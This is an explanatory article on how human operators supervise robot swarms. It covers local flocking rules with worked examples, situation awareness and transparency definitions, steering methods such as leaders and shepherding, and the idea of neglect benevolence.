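# Transparent and predictable human control of robot swarms

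## What is a robot swarm, and why is it hard for one person to follow?

A robot swarm is a large group of robots that coordinate through local rules. Each robot senses what is nearby, reacts to its neighbours and computes its own next movement. No robot or central computer holds a plan for the group. Engineers took the idea from ant colonies, fish schools and bird flocks. They value swarms because the group keeps working when single robots fail and can grow without a redesign. Proposed uses include search and rescue, environmental monitoring and sea exploration. The local rules can produce patterns across the whole group, such as a flock or an even spread over an area, that nobody programmed into any single robot. These patterns are called emergent behaviours.

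Most plans for using swarms outside the laboratory keep a person in charge, an operator who monitors and guides the swarm, usually from a remote screen. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015), the first survey of the field, gave three reasons for having an operator: they can notice when the robots' automatic behaviour falls short, may have information that the robots cannot sense, and can pass on changes to the mission's goals. To do this, the operator must be able to tell what the swarm is doing and roughly what it will do next, which is hard.

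### Swarms and fleets

A swarm differs from a centrally planned fleet, in which one computer assigns tasks and routes to every robot. *Facultative Swarming* (Zhou and Hunt, 2026) gives examples of both. Warehouse systems route hundreds of mobile robots through a central planner, and motion-capture systems guide drones through choreographed formations. The Kilobots are a swarm of about a thousand simple robots that assemble themselves into structures, and at that scale central planning is computationally intractable. Central planning is efficient and lets engineers verify the robots' behaviour in advance, but it is brittle when communication fails. Swarms tolerate communication failures better, but they are less efficient and their behaviour is harder to verify in advance.

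A fleet's planner stores each robot's task and route, so an interface can show them to the operator, but a swarm has no such record.

Many systems called swarms are really fleets. In the dissertation *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, Walker (2017) complained that much supposed swarm research relied on a central planner or could not scale to larger numbers. In *A review of human swarm interaction*, Barca (2026) judged one virtual-reality "swarm" interface closer to an ordinary multi-robot system because every robot depended on a control centre. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists pointed out that the drones at the 2018 Winter Olympics flew a programmed pattern and did not interact. In *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026), the London defence think tank RUSI prefers the plainer description "single operator, multi-platform"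 for military drones.

*Drones Aren't Swarming Yet — But They Could* (Bates and Quick, 2025) goes furthest, reporting "no evidence of true drone swarming, anywhere" after interviews with at least a hundred specialists. Bates has a financial interest in this conclusion, because the article urges the Pentagon to buy software for distributed systems, which Bates's company licenses. The article also uses an unusually demanding definition, in which the members of a true swarm continuously agree on a shared picture of the situation. Robots in a classic laboratory swarm have no such picture, so the claim is about defence drones and gives little reason to doubt that the Kilobots are a swarm. On the civilian side, *Roadmap for Animate Matter* (2024) found no commercial applications of swarm robotics as of mid-2024.

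In *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, Vega and Nowzari (2025) define a swarm as several similar agents that produce a recognisable group behaviour. Each agent must sense and act for itself, the agents must influence one another, and there must be no leader or outside control. A starling flock meets these conditions, but a drone light show does not, because the drones have no agency of their own and are centrally controlled. Taken literally, the last condition would also exclude any swarm that takes direction from a person, and Vega and Nowzari concede that it is "semantically complicated". A looser test suits supervised swarms better. It requires that each robot compute its own movement from local information and that the operator only be able to influence that computation.

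An observer can't apply either test just by watching the robots. Vega and Nowzari imagine six objects moving evenly around a circle. They might be parts of one rigid body, like ducks on a merry-go-round. An outside force might be moving each one separately. Each might be a robot that has a one-bit sensor and turns one way when it detects another robot ahead and the opposite way when it doesn't. Or each might run a controller designed to hold a circle around a target. All four cases look the same to an observer, but only the robots with the one-bit sensor pass the checklist. This becomes a practical problem when something disturbs the circle, because the four mechanisms may respond differently.

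A system can also switch between central and local control. Zhou and Hunt propose robots that follow a central planner while conditions allow and fall back on local rules when they don't, for example when the radio link fails. So far they have shown this switching only in simulation, and only for an overloaded planner. They acknowledge that such a system would demand a lot of an operator, who would have to track which mode each part of the group is in.

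### How local rules make a group behaviour

The rules themselves can be very short. In Walker's simulator, every robot repeatedly computes a goal vector, an arrow that gives the direction and speed it should move in next. In its full form the sum is

$$\vec{g} = w_r\,\vec{r} + w_a\,\vec{a} + w_c\,\vec{c}$$

The repulsion vector $\vec{r}$ points away from neighbours that are too close. The robot calculates it by adding up the vectors from each of those neighbours to itself. The alignment vector $\vec{a}$ is the average of the neighbours' own alignment vectors, so it steers the robot in the direction the others are heading. The cohesion vector $\vec{c}$ points towards the middle of the neighbours. The weights $w_r$, $w_a$ and $w_c$ are numbers that set how much each vector counts.

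"Neighbour" means a robot within a maximum range, written here as $R$. Walker also used a close range $d_1$ and a middle range $d_2$ to decide which neighbours repel. By dropping terms and changing that distance, he obtained three standard behaviours from the one sum:

| Behaviour | Terms in the sum | Neighbours that repel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendezvous | repulsion and cohesion | those within $d_1$ | the robots gather at a point |
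| Flocking | repulsion, alignment and cohesion | those within $d_2$ | the robots move together in one direction |
| Dispersion | repulsion only | those within $R$ | the robots spread out until neighbours are about $R$ apart |

For rendezvous, the cohesion vector points to the centre of a rectangle drawn around the neighbours, while for flocking it is the average of the arrows to them. There are several ways to steer a swarm. Walker's flocks use leaders, a few robots that take their heading from the operator and ignore repulsion. Any robot in range of a leader copies the nearest leader.

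To illustrate the arithmetic with an invented example, suppose a robot in a flock is at the origin, facing east, with no leader in range. Let $d_2$ be 4 metres and $R$ be 10 metres, and let the weights be $w_r = 1$, $w_a = 2$ and $w_c = 1$. Robot A is at (2, 0), two metres to the east, and Robot B is at (4, 6), about seven metres away. Both are heading north, written as the arrow (0, 1). Robot C is at (12, 5), 13 metres away.

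1. C is out of range and drops out of the sum.
2. Only A is within 4 metres, so the repulsion vector is the arrow from A to the robot: (−2, 0).
3. A and B both head north, so the alignment vector is (0, 1).
4. The average of the arrows to A and B gives the cohesion vector: (3, 3).
5. The goal vector is 1 × (−2, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) + 1 × (3, 3) = (1, 5), which points almost due north.

The robot cannot immediately go there, because Walker's simulator caps speed and turning rate and runs 60 updates a second. With caps of, say, 1.2 metres and 90 degrees per second, the robot can turn 1.5 degrees and advance 2 centimetres in one update. It needs to turn about 79 degrees, so after this update it is still moving almost due east. Even if the goal vector stayed the same, the turn would take 53 updates, or nearly a second.

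During that second, anyone watching the screen would see the robot travelling east even though its rules already direct it north. In a real flock, the neighbours are also recomputing their own sums, so the goal vector keeps shifting, and a change of direction at one edge has to pass from neighbour to neighbour before it reaches the other. The robot also calculates nothing about the flock as a whole. The flock is made up of the positions and headings of all the robots, and the robot in the example used those of only two.

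### What makes the operator's job hard

In a fleet, an operator can send a single robot somewhere else. In a swarm, Walker notes, a central user typically cannot address robots individually or specify the group's behaviour directly. The user can only influence how the robots interact and wait for the group to respond.

It is hard for an operator to tell whether the swarm has responded, because the state of the whole swarm is not stored anywhere. Kolling and colleagues observe that a remote operator needs information gathered at a remote point, whereas a distributed algorithm running on the robots does not. The robots' positions and headings, or a summary of them, therefore have to be collected and sent to the operator over a link.

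That link may be narrow. Walker gives the example of 200 robots that each report two coordinates, a heading and a speed as 16-bit numbers. One update takes 200 × 4 × 16 = 12,800 bits. At the simulator's 60 updates a second, that would come to 768,000 bits per second. Walker thought a single update was manageable even from the Moon, but that several updates a second would far exceed what links from places like the deep ocean could carry. Delay is a separate problem that more bandwidth does not solve. A signal from Mars takes between 3 and 22 minutes, depending on where the planets are in their orbits. Barca counts latency among the main barriers to knowing a swarm's current state even on Earth, and adds that in military use an adversary will often jam the radio.

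Even with a perfect link, the operator would face hundreds of moving dots. Steane, Oakes and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Swarm Partnerships*, reviewed 55 articles on the human side of swarming and concluded that an aerial swarm produces far more data than a single drone and demands far more multitasking, with several kinds of sensor reporting from several viewpoints at once. They expected this to cause heavy workload, mental fatigue and a loss of overview.

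Kolling and colleagues describe how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots, $n$. If each robot works independently and needs its own share of attention, effort grows in proportion to $n$. If the operator also has to manage interactions between robots, as when several of them push one box, effort grows faster than $n$. Ideally, the operator of a swarm would give one command to the whole group, and two thousand robots would take no more effort than twenty. This works only while the swarm behaves as a single unit. Effort starts to climb again once the operator has to divide the swarm or give its parts separate commands.

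One person has already supervised 174 ground and air vehicles, according to Barca, but that number doesn't show how well the operator understood them.

### Two ways to measure understanding

Researchers who test operators' understanding use the psychological concept of situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. Awareness can fail at any level. For example, an operator may see every dot on the screen but not realise that the robots are dispersing. Experiments on swarms now measure situation awareness directly. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025), for example, assesses it alongside task performance in people who guide a swarm from a tablet. Steane and colleagues report that degraded data transmission is a major cause of lost awareness.

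A mental model is what the operator believes about how the swarm works. It lasts longer than awareness of any one moment, and the operator uses it to predict what the swarm will do. Asking people to describe their mental model has limited use, because they may recite the rules correctly and still misjudge the result. Experimenters therefore test whether an operator can recognise the swarm's current behaviour and predict where the robots will end up.

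The two can differ, as in this invented example. Forty robots are flocking north through a damaged factory to look for survivors. They follow the rules above, with a maximum range of 10 metres and no leaders. A heap of rubble 16 metres wide blocks the middle of the hall, so twenty-five robots go round its western side and fifteen round its eastern side.

Flocks split like this because each robot stays close only to its neighbors, and no robot detects that the flock has become two. SIGGRAPH's *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, a teaching page on the computer-graphics model behind many flocking rules, explains that most members of a dividing flock are undisturbed because their immediate surroundings look much the same.

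The operator may not detect the split either. Suppose the link is poor and the screen shows only the swarm's average position and spread. If the centres of the two groups are 24 metres apart, the average lies 9 metres from the centre of the larger group, in the middle of the rubble, where there are no robots. The spread has grown, but it would also have grown if the robots had begun to disperse. An operator can therefore perceive the wider spread without understanding that the flock has divided around an obstacle.

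Projection then depends on the operator's mental model. The gap is wider than 10 metres, so no robot has a neighbour on the other side, and no cohesion acts across it. Both groups will continue north side by side until a wall, a chance turn or a command brings some of their members within range of each other. An operator who thinks of the flock as one animal, or as a team with a plan, will expect the halves to rejoin once they are past the rubble, and will wait for that to happen.

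A command may not close the gap between the two groups. Zhou and Hunt expect radio contact with part of a group to be lost in this kind of mission, and the fifteen robots behind the rubble are more likely to drop out. If the operator orders the swarm to turn west and only the western group receives the order, the two groups will move further apart.

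## What do transparency, explainability and predictability mean for a swarm?

In the factory example, the operator needed to know that the flock had split, why, and whether the two groups would meet again. Most researchers would count all of this as part of transparency, but they disagree about how its parts relate and what else it includes.

### Competing definitions

Hepworth, Baxter and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Swarm-Teaming Transparency and Trust Architecture*, attribute the confusion partly to overlapping terms, since some authors use interpretability and explainability as synonyms. They use transparency as the umbrella term for interpretability, explainability and predictability, and base their proposed architecture for transparency and trust between people and swarms on these definitions. The roboticist Julie Adams of Oregon State University also treats transparency as the overall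 concept.

Under this umbrella term, interpretability is how well a person can understand the terms used to present the swarm's states and messages. Explainability is the system's ability to give reasons for what it did or plans to do. Predictability is how accurately a person can predict what the swarm will do, so it depends on the person as well as the robots.

Other papers define these terms differently. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), which describes software for emergency-response drones, treats transparency as a combination of observability and predictability, and includes knowing how a machine makes its decisions in predictability. In *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, Woodgate, Collins and colleagues define transparency more narrowly, as the degree to which an observer can access the relevant information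 about something. Whether the observer can understand that information is a matter of interpretability. Under this definition, a file listing every robot's coordinates would make a swarm's movements transparent, even if no operator could read it fast enough to notice that the swarm had split.

Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a November report on drone swarms in disaster response, separates transparency, traceability and explainability. Transparency means having a workable understanding of how the data, algorithms and decision rules fit together. Traceability means being able to reconstruct what the swarm did from records that nobody can secretly alter. Explainability means giving people reasons that suit their role and the moment, so that they can anticipate what the swarm will do and intervene. Longo wants records as well as explanations, because explanations alone may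 not reveal emergent behaviour or how the robots coordinated. Predictability is not a separate category, although it is what an operator needs most during a mission.

Because of these differences, two teams could both report that they had increased transparency when one had added data to a screen and the other had improved operators' forecasts. Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*, tested two decision algorithms and two displays with operators who each supervised four groups of 200 simulated drones. They judged transparency by several measures, including comprehension, usability and performance, and no single combination of algorithm and display was best. The umbrella definition is therefore useful only if experimenters also report which part of transparency they improved.

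### The three-level model

The most influential scheme for displays came from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, define transparency as a quality of an interface: how well it helps an operator comprehend an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. An agent here is a robot or program that acts on its own towards a goal. Their model borrows its three levels from situation awareness, and each level specifies what the operator should be able to see. Applied to the divided flock, it would look like this:

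| Level | What the interface shows | In the factory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed actions | Groups of 25 and 15 robots are moving north on either side of the rubble, with their centres 24 metres apart. |
| 2 | Reasoning and constraints | Robots respond only to neighbours within 10 metres. None has a neighbour across the rubble, so no cohesion acts between the groups. |
| 3 | Projected outcome and its uncertainty | The groups will probably stay apart until they reach a wall. The forecast for the eastern group is less certain because its radio contact is poor. |

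In the original theory of situation awareness, each level builds on the one below. Chen and colleagues instead treat their levels as separate aspects of transparency, and an operator may not need all of them. An operator with five seconds to decide whether to order a turn could rely on the current state and the forecast, and review the reasoning later.

The model assumes an agent with something to disclose. *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019) describes it as giving the operator insight into the agent's model of the world, to compare with his or her own. A swarm has no single model of the world that the operator could use for this comparison.

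### From one machine to a swarm

Roundtree, Goodrich and Adams (2019), in *Transparency*, examined the factors that affect transparency in other human–machine systems and the problems that could arise when designers apply the same criteria to swarms. They found that earlier research on swarm transparency had assumed perfect communication. They argue that real swarms won't have it, because large numbers of robots strain human processing, emergent behaviour changes with the environment, and bandwidth is limited.

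A swarm has no stored plan or group state to display, so software has to work out each level of the three-level model from scattered reports. It must group the robots by position to find the two flocks, identify the gap as the cause, and run a simulation to predict what might happen next. Any of these steps can go wrong. If the reports from five eastern robots are lost, the screen may show a group of ten. The model attaches uncertainty to forecasts, but in a swarm even the current state is an estimate, and the display should mark it as one.

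The designer also has to choose what to describe. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* calls for the operator to understand exactly what each agent is doing. That could work for a few drones, but not for hundreds. Brown, Goodrich and colleagues (2016) argue in *Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction* that operators should perceive and manage the state of the group as a whole.

### How one property can exist without another

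Suppose an operator has watched dozens of flocks divide around the same heap of rubble, and none has rejoined before reaching the far wall. The operator can predict what the next divided flock will do without knowing any of its rules, so the swarm is predictable but unexplained. However, the operator could not foresee from experience alone how a change to the robots would affect the flock. If an engineer fits sensors with a range of 30 metres, for example, robots on opposite sides of the rubble may detect each other, and cohesion will then start to draw the groups together.

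A swarm can also be explained but unpredictable. Brown and colleagues used simulated robots that steer by repulsion, alignment and attraction, much as Walker's do. With the same rules and the same settings, the group can settle into a flock or into a torus, a ring in which the robots circle a common centre. Chance plays a part as well, because the probability that robot $i$ detects robot $j$ at any moment is

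$$p_{ij} = \min\left(1, \frac{1}{d_{ij}}\right)$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them. A robot four units away is therefore visible only a quarter of the time. Someone could know the whole program and still be unable to say which pattern will form, since that depends on how the robots start out and what disturbs them. Once a pattern has formed, prediction becomes much easier. Both patterns are what mathematicians call attractors, stable states to which the group returns after a small disturbance.

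Interpretability can exist without either of the others. The message "two groups" is clear, but it doesn't explain why the flock split or predict what it will do next. Traceability can also exist alone. A complete log would let an investigator find when the last pair of robots lost contact across the rubble, but it would not help an operator waiting for the flock to rejoin.

### Whose reasons does an explanation give?

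Explaining a decision normally means giving the decider's reasons, but no robot decided that the flock should divide. An explanation could instead refer to the individual robots' rules, the state of the group or the designer's purpose.

A rule-based explanation might state that a robot turned west because most of its neighbours were to the west. An engineer can check this against the robot's program and sensor record, but could write such a statement for each of the forty robots without ever mentioning a split. *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026) identifies this as an open problem, since existing methods have difficulty explaining systematically why local behaviour produces intelligent group behaviour. The problem is harder for the robots in that paper because they learn from rewards and have no short, hand-written sum that an engineer could inspect. The paper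 proposes an explanation of how simple rewards lead to group behaviour. It checks this explanation in a task where robots assemble into a shape, by comparing values from the "critic", the part of the learning system that estimates future reward, for robots inside and outside the target region.

An explanation at the level of the group would be that the flock has split in two. Brown and colleagues argue for this level by reasoning that if people naturally manage swarms through stable patterns, such patterns must exist, and people must be able to recognise them from incomplete information, switch between them and modify them. They offer evidence for each of these consequences but concede that this does not prove the original claim. Even if the claim is right, it concerns what operators can perceive and influence, and a description of the group's state may still leave out the cause. *Physics-Informed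 Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) similarly distinguishes "collective behaviour", which is anything robots do together, however it comes about, from "emergent behaviour", which arises from local interactions. "The flock has split" describes a collective behaviour, and adding that the gap is wider than the robots' sensing range makes it an explanation.

The designer included cohesion in the rules to keep the robots together, so the split is a side effect of the obstacle, not a tactic for searching both sides. An operator could easily confuse the two. Chen and colleagues, drawing on earlier research into trust in automation, include purpose among the things an operator should understand. But knowing that the designer wanted a single flock doesn't explain why it split in two.

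Woodgate and colleagues offer a way to choose between these explanations. A committee can form a joint intention and act almost as one agent, so its intentions explain what it does. People who merely share a label, such as welfare recipients, act separately, so the explanation lies in the causal history of their behaviour. A swarm fits neither description neatly, because its robots constantly influence one another but share no intention. The lack of a joint intention seems to favour a causal account. Saying that the swarm "chose" to go round both sides implies that it had a plan, which is the same belief that leads an operator to wait for a reunion. A causal account cites only the gap and the robots' range, so it doesn't imply a plan.

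### Measuring understanding

Predictability is the easiest property to measure. In *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States* (2016), Walker and two colleagues showed participants swarms performing one of three behaviours and asked them to predict the swarm's future state. An experimenter can score such a prediction by the distance $\lVert \hat{c} - c \rVert$ between the swarm's predicted centre $\hat{c}$ and its actual centre $c$.

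This score can hide a badly wrong mental model. Suppose the operator in the factory expects the two groups to close up around their average position as they move north. They stay 24 metres apart, but the average ends up exactly where the operator said it would, so the error is zero. Now score the robots one by one, treating each as if it were at the centre of its group. Twenty-five robots are 9 metres from the predicted place and fifteen are 15 metres from it. The mean error is

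$$\frac{25 \times 9 + 15 \times 15}{40} = 11.25 \text{ metres}$$

Some of the error in an operator's forecasts also comes from the swarm itself. If repeated runs from the same starting conditions end in a flock half the time and in a torus the other half, even a perfectly informed operator will be right only about half the time. A fair test therefore compares the operator's forecasts with the best possible forecasts.

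Predictions can also be used to test explanations. Woodgate and colleagues propose comparing the inferences people make from past observations alone with those they make when they also receive an explanation. A useful explanation is truthful and improves the inferences, so one that people enjoy but that doesn't improve their predictions would fail the test.

Probe questions can test the rest of a mental model. The experimenter pauses the simulation, usually hides the display, and asks the operator about the situation. For the divided flock, the questions might be how many groups there are, why they are not moving together, and whether any western robot will detect an eastern one in the next minute. Each question tests one level of situation awareness, so the answers show where the operator's understanding fails.

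*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reports an experiment of this kind with a single robot, a simulated mule that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Participants watched for threats while monitoring the robot on four versions of a display. They understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its future state better when the display included all three levels than when it showed only the first two. The effect on comprehension was modest, accounting for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. That a forecast helped people understand reasons suggests that the levels are less separate in use than in theory. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further gain.

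Barnes and colleagues note that research on this model is limited because it tested static decisions, each "a frozen slice of time". An operator has to keep understanding the swarm as it changes, and one correct answer during a pause does not show that they will. Roundtree and colleagues also measured team performance, which covers a longer period but is only an indirect measure of the operator's understanding, since a capable swarm may finish a task even when its operator is confused.

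The easiest method is to ask operators how well they understood the swarm. Self-ratings can identify a confusing display, but they measure confidence, and an operator can become confident in a false model through ordinary experience. For example, an operator who thinks of the flock as a single animal and one who knows that each robot follows only its neighbours will both predict correctly as long as the flock stays together. Both will grow more confident as this continues, and their predictions will differ only when the flock meets an obstacle wide enough to divide it.

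More information may make the problem worse. Longo, reviewing research on remote operators, warns that a constant flow of data can inflate an "illusion of control", and that operators may then feel especially powerless when sensors are jammed or reports conflict. Longo did not measure how well swarm operators judge their own understanding. An experimenter measuring this would have to record each operator's confidence before a prediction and compare it with the result. The test would have to include cases, like the divided flock, where the wrong model and the right one lead to different answers.

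## How can a person steer a swarm, and why do commands have delayed effects?

An operator who commands a swarm is predicting that the robots' local rules will turn the command into the intended group behaviour. Walker describes four ways to give commands. The operator can switch the robots to another behaviour, change the parameters of the current one, alter the surroundings that the robots sense, or control a few robots that influence the rest. Many systems combine these methods, which differ in what the operator must know and in how closely the result follows the command.

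### Switching behaviours

The operator switches behaviours by choosing from a library of rules stored on the robots, such as rendezvous and dispersion. The interface sends out the choice, and every robot that receives it starts running the new rule. The robots avoid obstacles and keep their spacing on their own, so commands can be infrequent and need little bandwidth.

The operator must recognise what the swarm is doing now, know what each behaviour will produce from that starting point, and judge when to switch. It is easy to predict that dispersing robots will spread out, but their final positions also depend on walls and on where they started. In an experiment that Walker reviews, participants chose between dispersion and rendezvous to make the swarm cover as much of an obstacle-filled space as possible. Their average rose with practice from 60 to 80 per cent correct over 50 trials, but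 they still often chose wrongly.

### Changing parameters

Raising the cohesion weight $w_c$ in Walker's flocking sum should pull the flock closer together. To use such a control well, the operator must predict how a number that acts on each robot separately will change the pattern of the whole group. This is harder than predicting the result of a switch, because a small change may have no visible effect or may tip the group into a different stable pattern. *Human-Swarm Interaction*, Kolling's overview of the field, lists predictability as a challenge for this method and says that operators need tools for choosing settings.

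One solution is to use parameters people know from everyday life. *Fluidic Body* (Eguchi, Yoshida and colleagues, 2026) makes small tabletop robots behave like a fluid that follows the operator's hand. The outline of the hand marks the area for the robots to fill. Opening the hand makes the fluid soft, closing it makes the fluid hard, and raising it spreads the robots out.

These gestures change two numbers. The viscosity, $\mu$, sets how strongly each robot matches its neighbours' velocities, and is 30 times higher in the hard setting. The reference density, $\rho_0$, sets the spacing between robots through a pressure:

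$$p_i = K\rho_0\left[\left(\frac{\rho_i}{\rho_0}\right)^{7} - 1\right]$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the local density around robot $i$, and $K$ is a stiffness constant. Positive pressure pushes robots apart and negative pressure draws them together. At a local density of 0.5, for example, robots in the soft setting ($\rho_0 = 0.4$) move apart, while robots in the hard setting ($\rho_0 = 0.6$) move closer together.

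A swarm can fail at a task because it is on the wrong setting. In simulations without a human operator, the soft swarm got past obstacles in 49 of 50 trials but pushed an object to its goal in only 18. The hard swarm moved the object every time but got past the obstacles in only 35 trials. The operator therefore has to know which setting to use at each point in a task.

Seventeen people then tried both the system and a controller that behaves the same way in every task, in virtual reality. When they had to push an object aside and bring 16 robots through the gap, all 17 succeeded with the fluid system and only 8 with the other controller. On two simpler tasks, neither success nor completion time differed significantly. On the combined task, participants also felt more strongly that their own movements drove the robots. In a demonstration with physical robots, the 88 participants agreed most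 strongly with this same idea. This is evidence that people felt in control, but Eguchi and colleagues did not measure whether comparing the swarm to a fluid helped people predict its behaviour. The robots are also only partly a swarm, because each robot computes pressure and viscosity from its neighbours, but the pull towards the hand's outline comes from a map of the whole workspace.

### Altering the environment

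The operator can instead change what the robots sense, without changing their rules. A virtual beacon switches any robot within range to a particular behaviour. A virtual pheromone, modelled on the scent trails of ants, is a slowly fading marker that robots detect. Walker cites a simulation in which operators used virtual pheromones to control up to 50,000 robots.

A broadcast acts once on the robots that receive it, whereas a beacon also affects robots that come within range later. An operator using a beacon must therefore predict which robots will come within range, when they will arrive, and what they will do once they have switched behavior.

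*Human Swarm Interaction* (Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, 2013) compared using beacons with selecting robots and commanding them directly. Thirty-two people used both methods, with the same seven behaviours, to collect information from targets that appeared at random. Untrained operators did better with direct selection. A simple autonomous swarm outperformed human operators in open environments, although people adapted better to environments with obstacles. Human control can therefore make a swarm perform worse when its own rules already suit the task.

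### Influencing leaders

An operator can steer a swarm by controlling only a few robots, called leaders, either continuously with a joystick or by sending them to a chosen point. The leaders' influence then spreads from neighbour to neighbour, so the operator must know which robots it can reach and how strongly and quickly they will respond.

Under explicit leadership, the other robots recognise the leader and pass on its instruction. Under tacit leadership, the leader looks like any other robot and influences its neighbours only by shifting the averages they compute. In an example from *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016), explicit leadership took 20 iterations and tacit leadership took 4,000. Explicit leadership also follows the operator's intention more accurately, but Walker reports that tacit leadership performed better when the robots' sensors had significant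 errors.

Brown and colleagues use a compromise that they call stakeholders, robots that respond to both the operator and their neighbours. A stakeholder replaces its usual attraction to its neighbours, $\hat{a}_i$, with a blend:

$$\hat{a}'_i = \frac{\rho\,\hat{q}_i + (1-\rho)\,\hat{a}_i}{\lVert \rho\,\hat{q}_i + (1-\rho)\,\hat{a}_i \rVert}$$

The arrow $\hat{q}_i$ points to the place the operator has chosen, and $\rho$ is the priority of the operator's input, not a density. At $\rho = 0$ the operator has no effect. At $\rho = 1$ the stakeholder is no longer attracted to its neighbours, but it still aligns with them and avoids collisions.

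In an earlier user study from the same group, people steered a flock equally well through stakeholders and through a leader that attracted the other robots. They did worse and had a higher workload with a "predator" that repelled the other robots. The robots fled from it, so the operator could influence each one only briefly, and the swarm tended to break up.

### Shepherding

Repulsion can still be the only option when nobody can command the members of the group. Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026), in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, have in mind groups such as bird flocks near airfields and schools of farmed fish. The operator controls a helper robot, and the animals move because they avoid it, as sheep avoid a sheepdog. In their simulation, agent $i$ updates its velocity at each step like this:

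$$\vec{v}_i(t+1) = \vec{v}_i(t) + w_s\vec{S}_i + w_a\vec{A}_i + w_c\vec{C}_i + w_r\vec{R}_i$$

Separation $\vec{S}_i$, alignment $\vec{A}_i$ and cohesion $\vec{C}_i$ work much like the repulsion, alignment and cohesion vectors in Walker's flock. The new force is repulsion from the helper:

$$\vec{R}_i = \left(\frac{1}{d_i} - \frac{1}{r_a}\right)\frac{\vec{x}_i - \vec{x}_a}{d_i} \quad \text{if } d_i < r_a, \text{ and } \vec{0} \text{ otherwise}$$

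Here $\vec{x}_i$ and $\vec{x}_a$ are the positions of the agent and the helper, $d_i$ is the distance between them, and $r_a$ is the range of the helper's influence. If the range is 10 metres, the helper pushes an agent 2 metres away with a strength of 1/2 − 1/10 = 0.4, and one 5 metres away with a strength of 0.1. An agent 12 metres away is out of range and moves only when its neighbours do, so the far side of a large group responds late.

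Pushing alone would scatter a loose group. Long, Sammut and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Review of Shepherding as a Bio-inspired Swarm-Robotics Guidance Approach*, describe a simple method by Daniel Strömbom and colleagues in which a single shepherd alternates between two actions:

1. **Collecting:** when an agent strays, the shepherd goes to the far side of it and pushes it back towards the group.
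2. **Driving:** when the group is together, the shepherd goes to the side opposite the goal and pushes the group forward.

In several simulations, the shepherd zigzagged behind the group without being programmed to. Herding fails if the agents are too fast or flee in unexpected directions. Long and colleagues report that shepherds did much better when they could move faster than the swarm, and had trouble when the slowest agents were far slower than the average. In another simulation, agents fled at an angle that varied randomly around the line directly away from the shepherd. A standard deviation of only 8 degrees made the shepherd struggle.

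An operator who drives the helper with a joystick has to work out where it should go at every moment. Yadav and colleagues also tested four buttons based on sheepdog commands, the kind of vocabulary on which other researchers build whole languages for people and swarms. Flank left and flank right send the helper around the group, drive makes it push from behind, and stop holds it still. When the operator presses drive, the helper heads for the point

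$$\vec{P} = \vec{C} - (R + d)\,\hat{u}$$

where $\vec{C}$ is the centre of the group, $R$ is the distance from there to its outermost member, $d$ is a safety margin, and $\hat{u}$ points from the centre to the goal. If the group reaches 6 metres from its centre, the margin is 3 metres and the goal is due north, the helper goes to a point 9 metres south of the centre. It keeps recalculating this point as the group moves.

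Twenty-four people used both interfaces in virtual reality, with 90 seconds per trial to herd 25 agents into a pen. They penned about 20 on average with the buttons and 10 with the joystick. Their workload was also lower with the buttons (9.66 against 11.87 on a 21-point scale), although 10 of the 24 preferred the joystick. The buttons had the advantage of software with the exact position of every agent, which a robot outdoors might not have. Loosely cohesive flocks also broke into smaller groups. The software left out groups of one or two when it calculated the centre, and the operator had no separate command for collecting them.

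Even the stop button has a delayed effect. The helper stands still, but agents within its range continue to move away from it.

### Why waiting can help

Most of these methods rely on robots influencing one another, so a swarm needs time to settle after a command, and a new command sent before it settles can disturb it. As a result, a swarm sometimes does better when the operator waits before giving the next command. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) explored this property, which they call neglect benevolence, in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*.

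Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, turned the idea into a formal definition. As Sycara summarises it, the definition starts from the swarm's dynamics, one command, a goal and a measure of performance. A state is neglect benevolent if giving the command in that state makes performance worse than waiting would. If the measure is the total time to reach the goal, this time is

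$$T(t) = t + \tau(x(t))$$

where $t$ is when the operator gives the command, $x(t)$ is the state that the swarm has reached by then, and $\tau$ is the time it still needs after the command. The swarm shows neglect benevolence if $T(t) < T(0)$ for some $t > 0$. Each second of waiting adds a second to the total, so waiting pays only if it shortens the remaining journey by more than that.

In a hypothetical example, a single robot starts at 0 metres and heads for a goal at 10 metres. Its speed in metres per second always equals its remaining distance in metres, so it slows as it approaches. The operator now wants it at 6 metres instead, and counts it as having arrived once it stays within 10 centimetres of that point.

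| Command given at | Robot's position then | Time still needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 4.09 s | 4.09 s |
| 0.5 s | 3.93 m | 3.03 s | 3.53 s |
| 0.89 s | 5.9 m | 0 s | 0.89 s |
| 2 s | 8.65 m | 3.28 s | 5.28 s |

If the operator sends a new command immediately, the robot slows down early because its new goal is closer than the old one. If the operator waits, the robot moves towards the new goal faster under the old command than it would under the new one. But if the operator waits too long, the robot overshoots and has to come back.

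Sycara reports a proof that all stable linear time-invariant systems have this property. These systems settle down, follow fixed rules, and change at rates that depend linearly on their current state, like the robot in the example. Even in these systems, not every command benefits from a delay. If the new goal were behind the robot, for instance, waiting would only make the robot arrive later. The proof also does not directly cover flocks whose members gain and lose neighbours as they move, since their dynamics are not linear.

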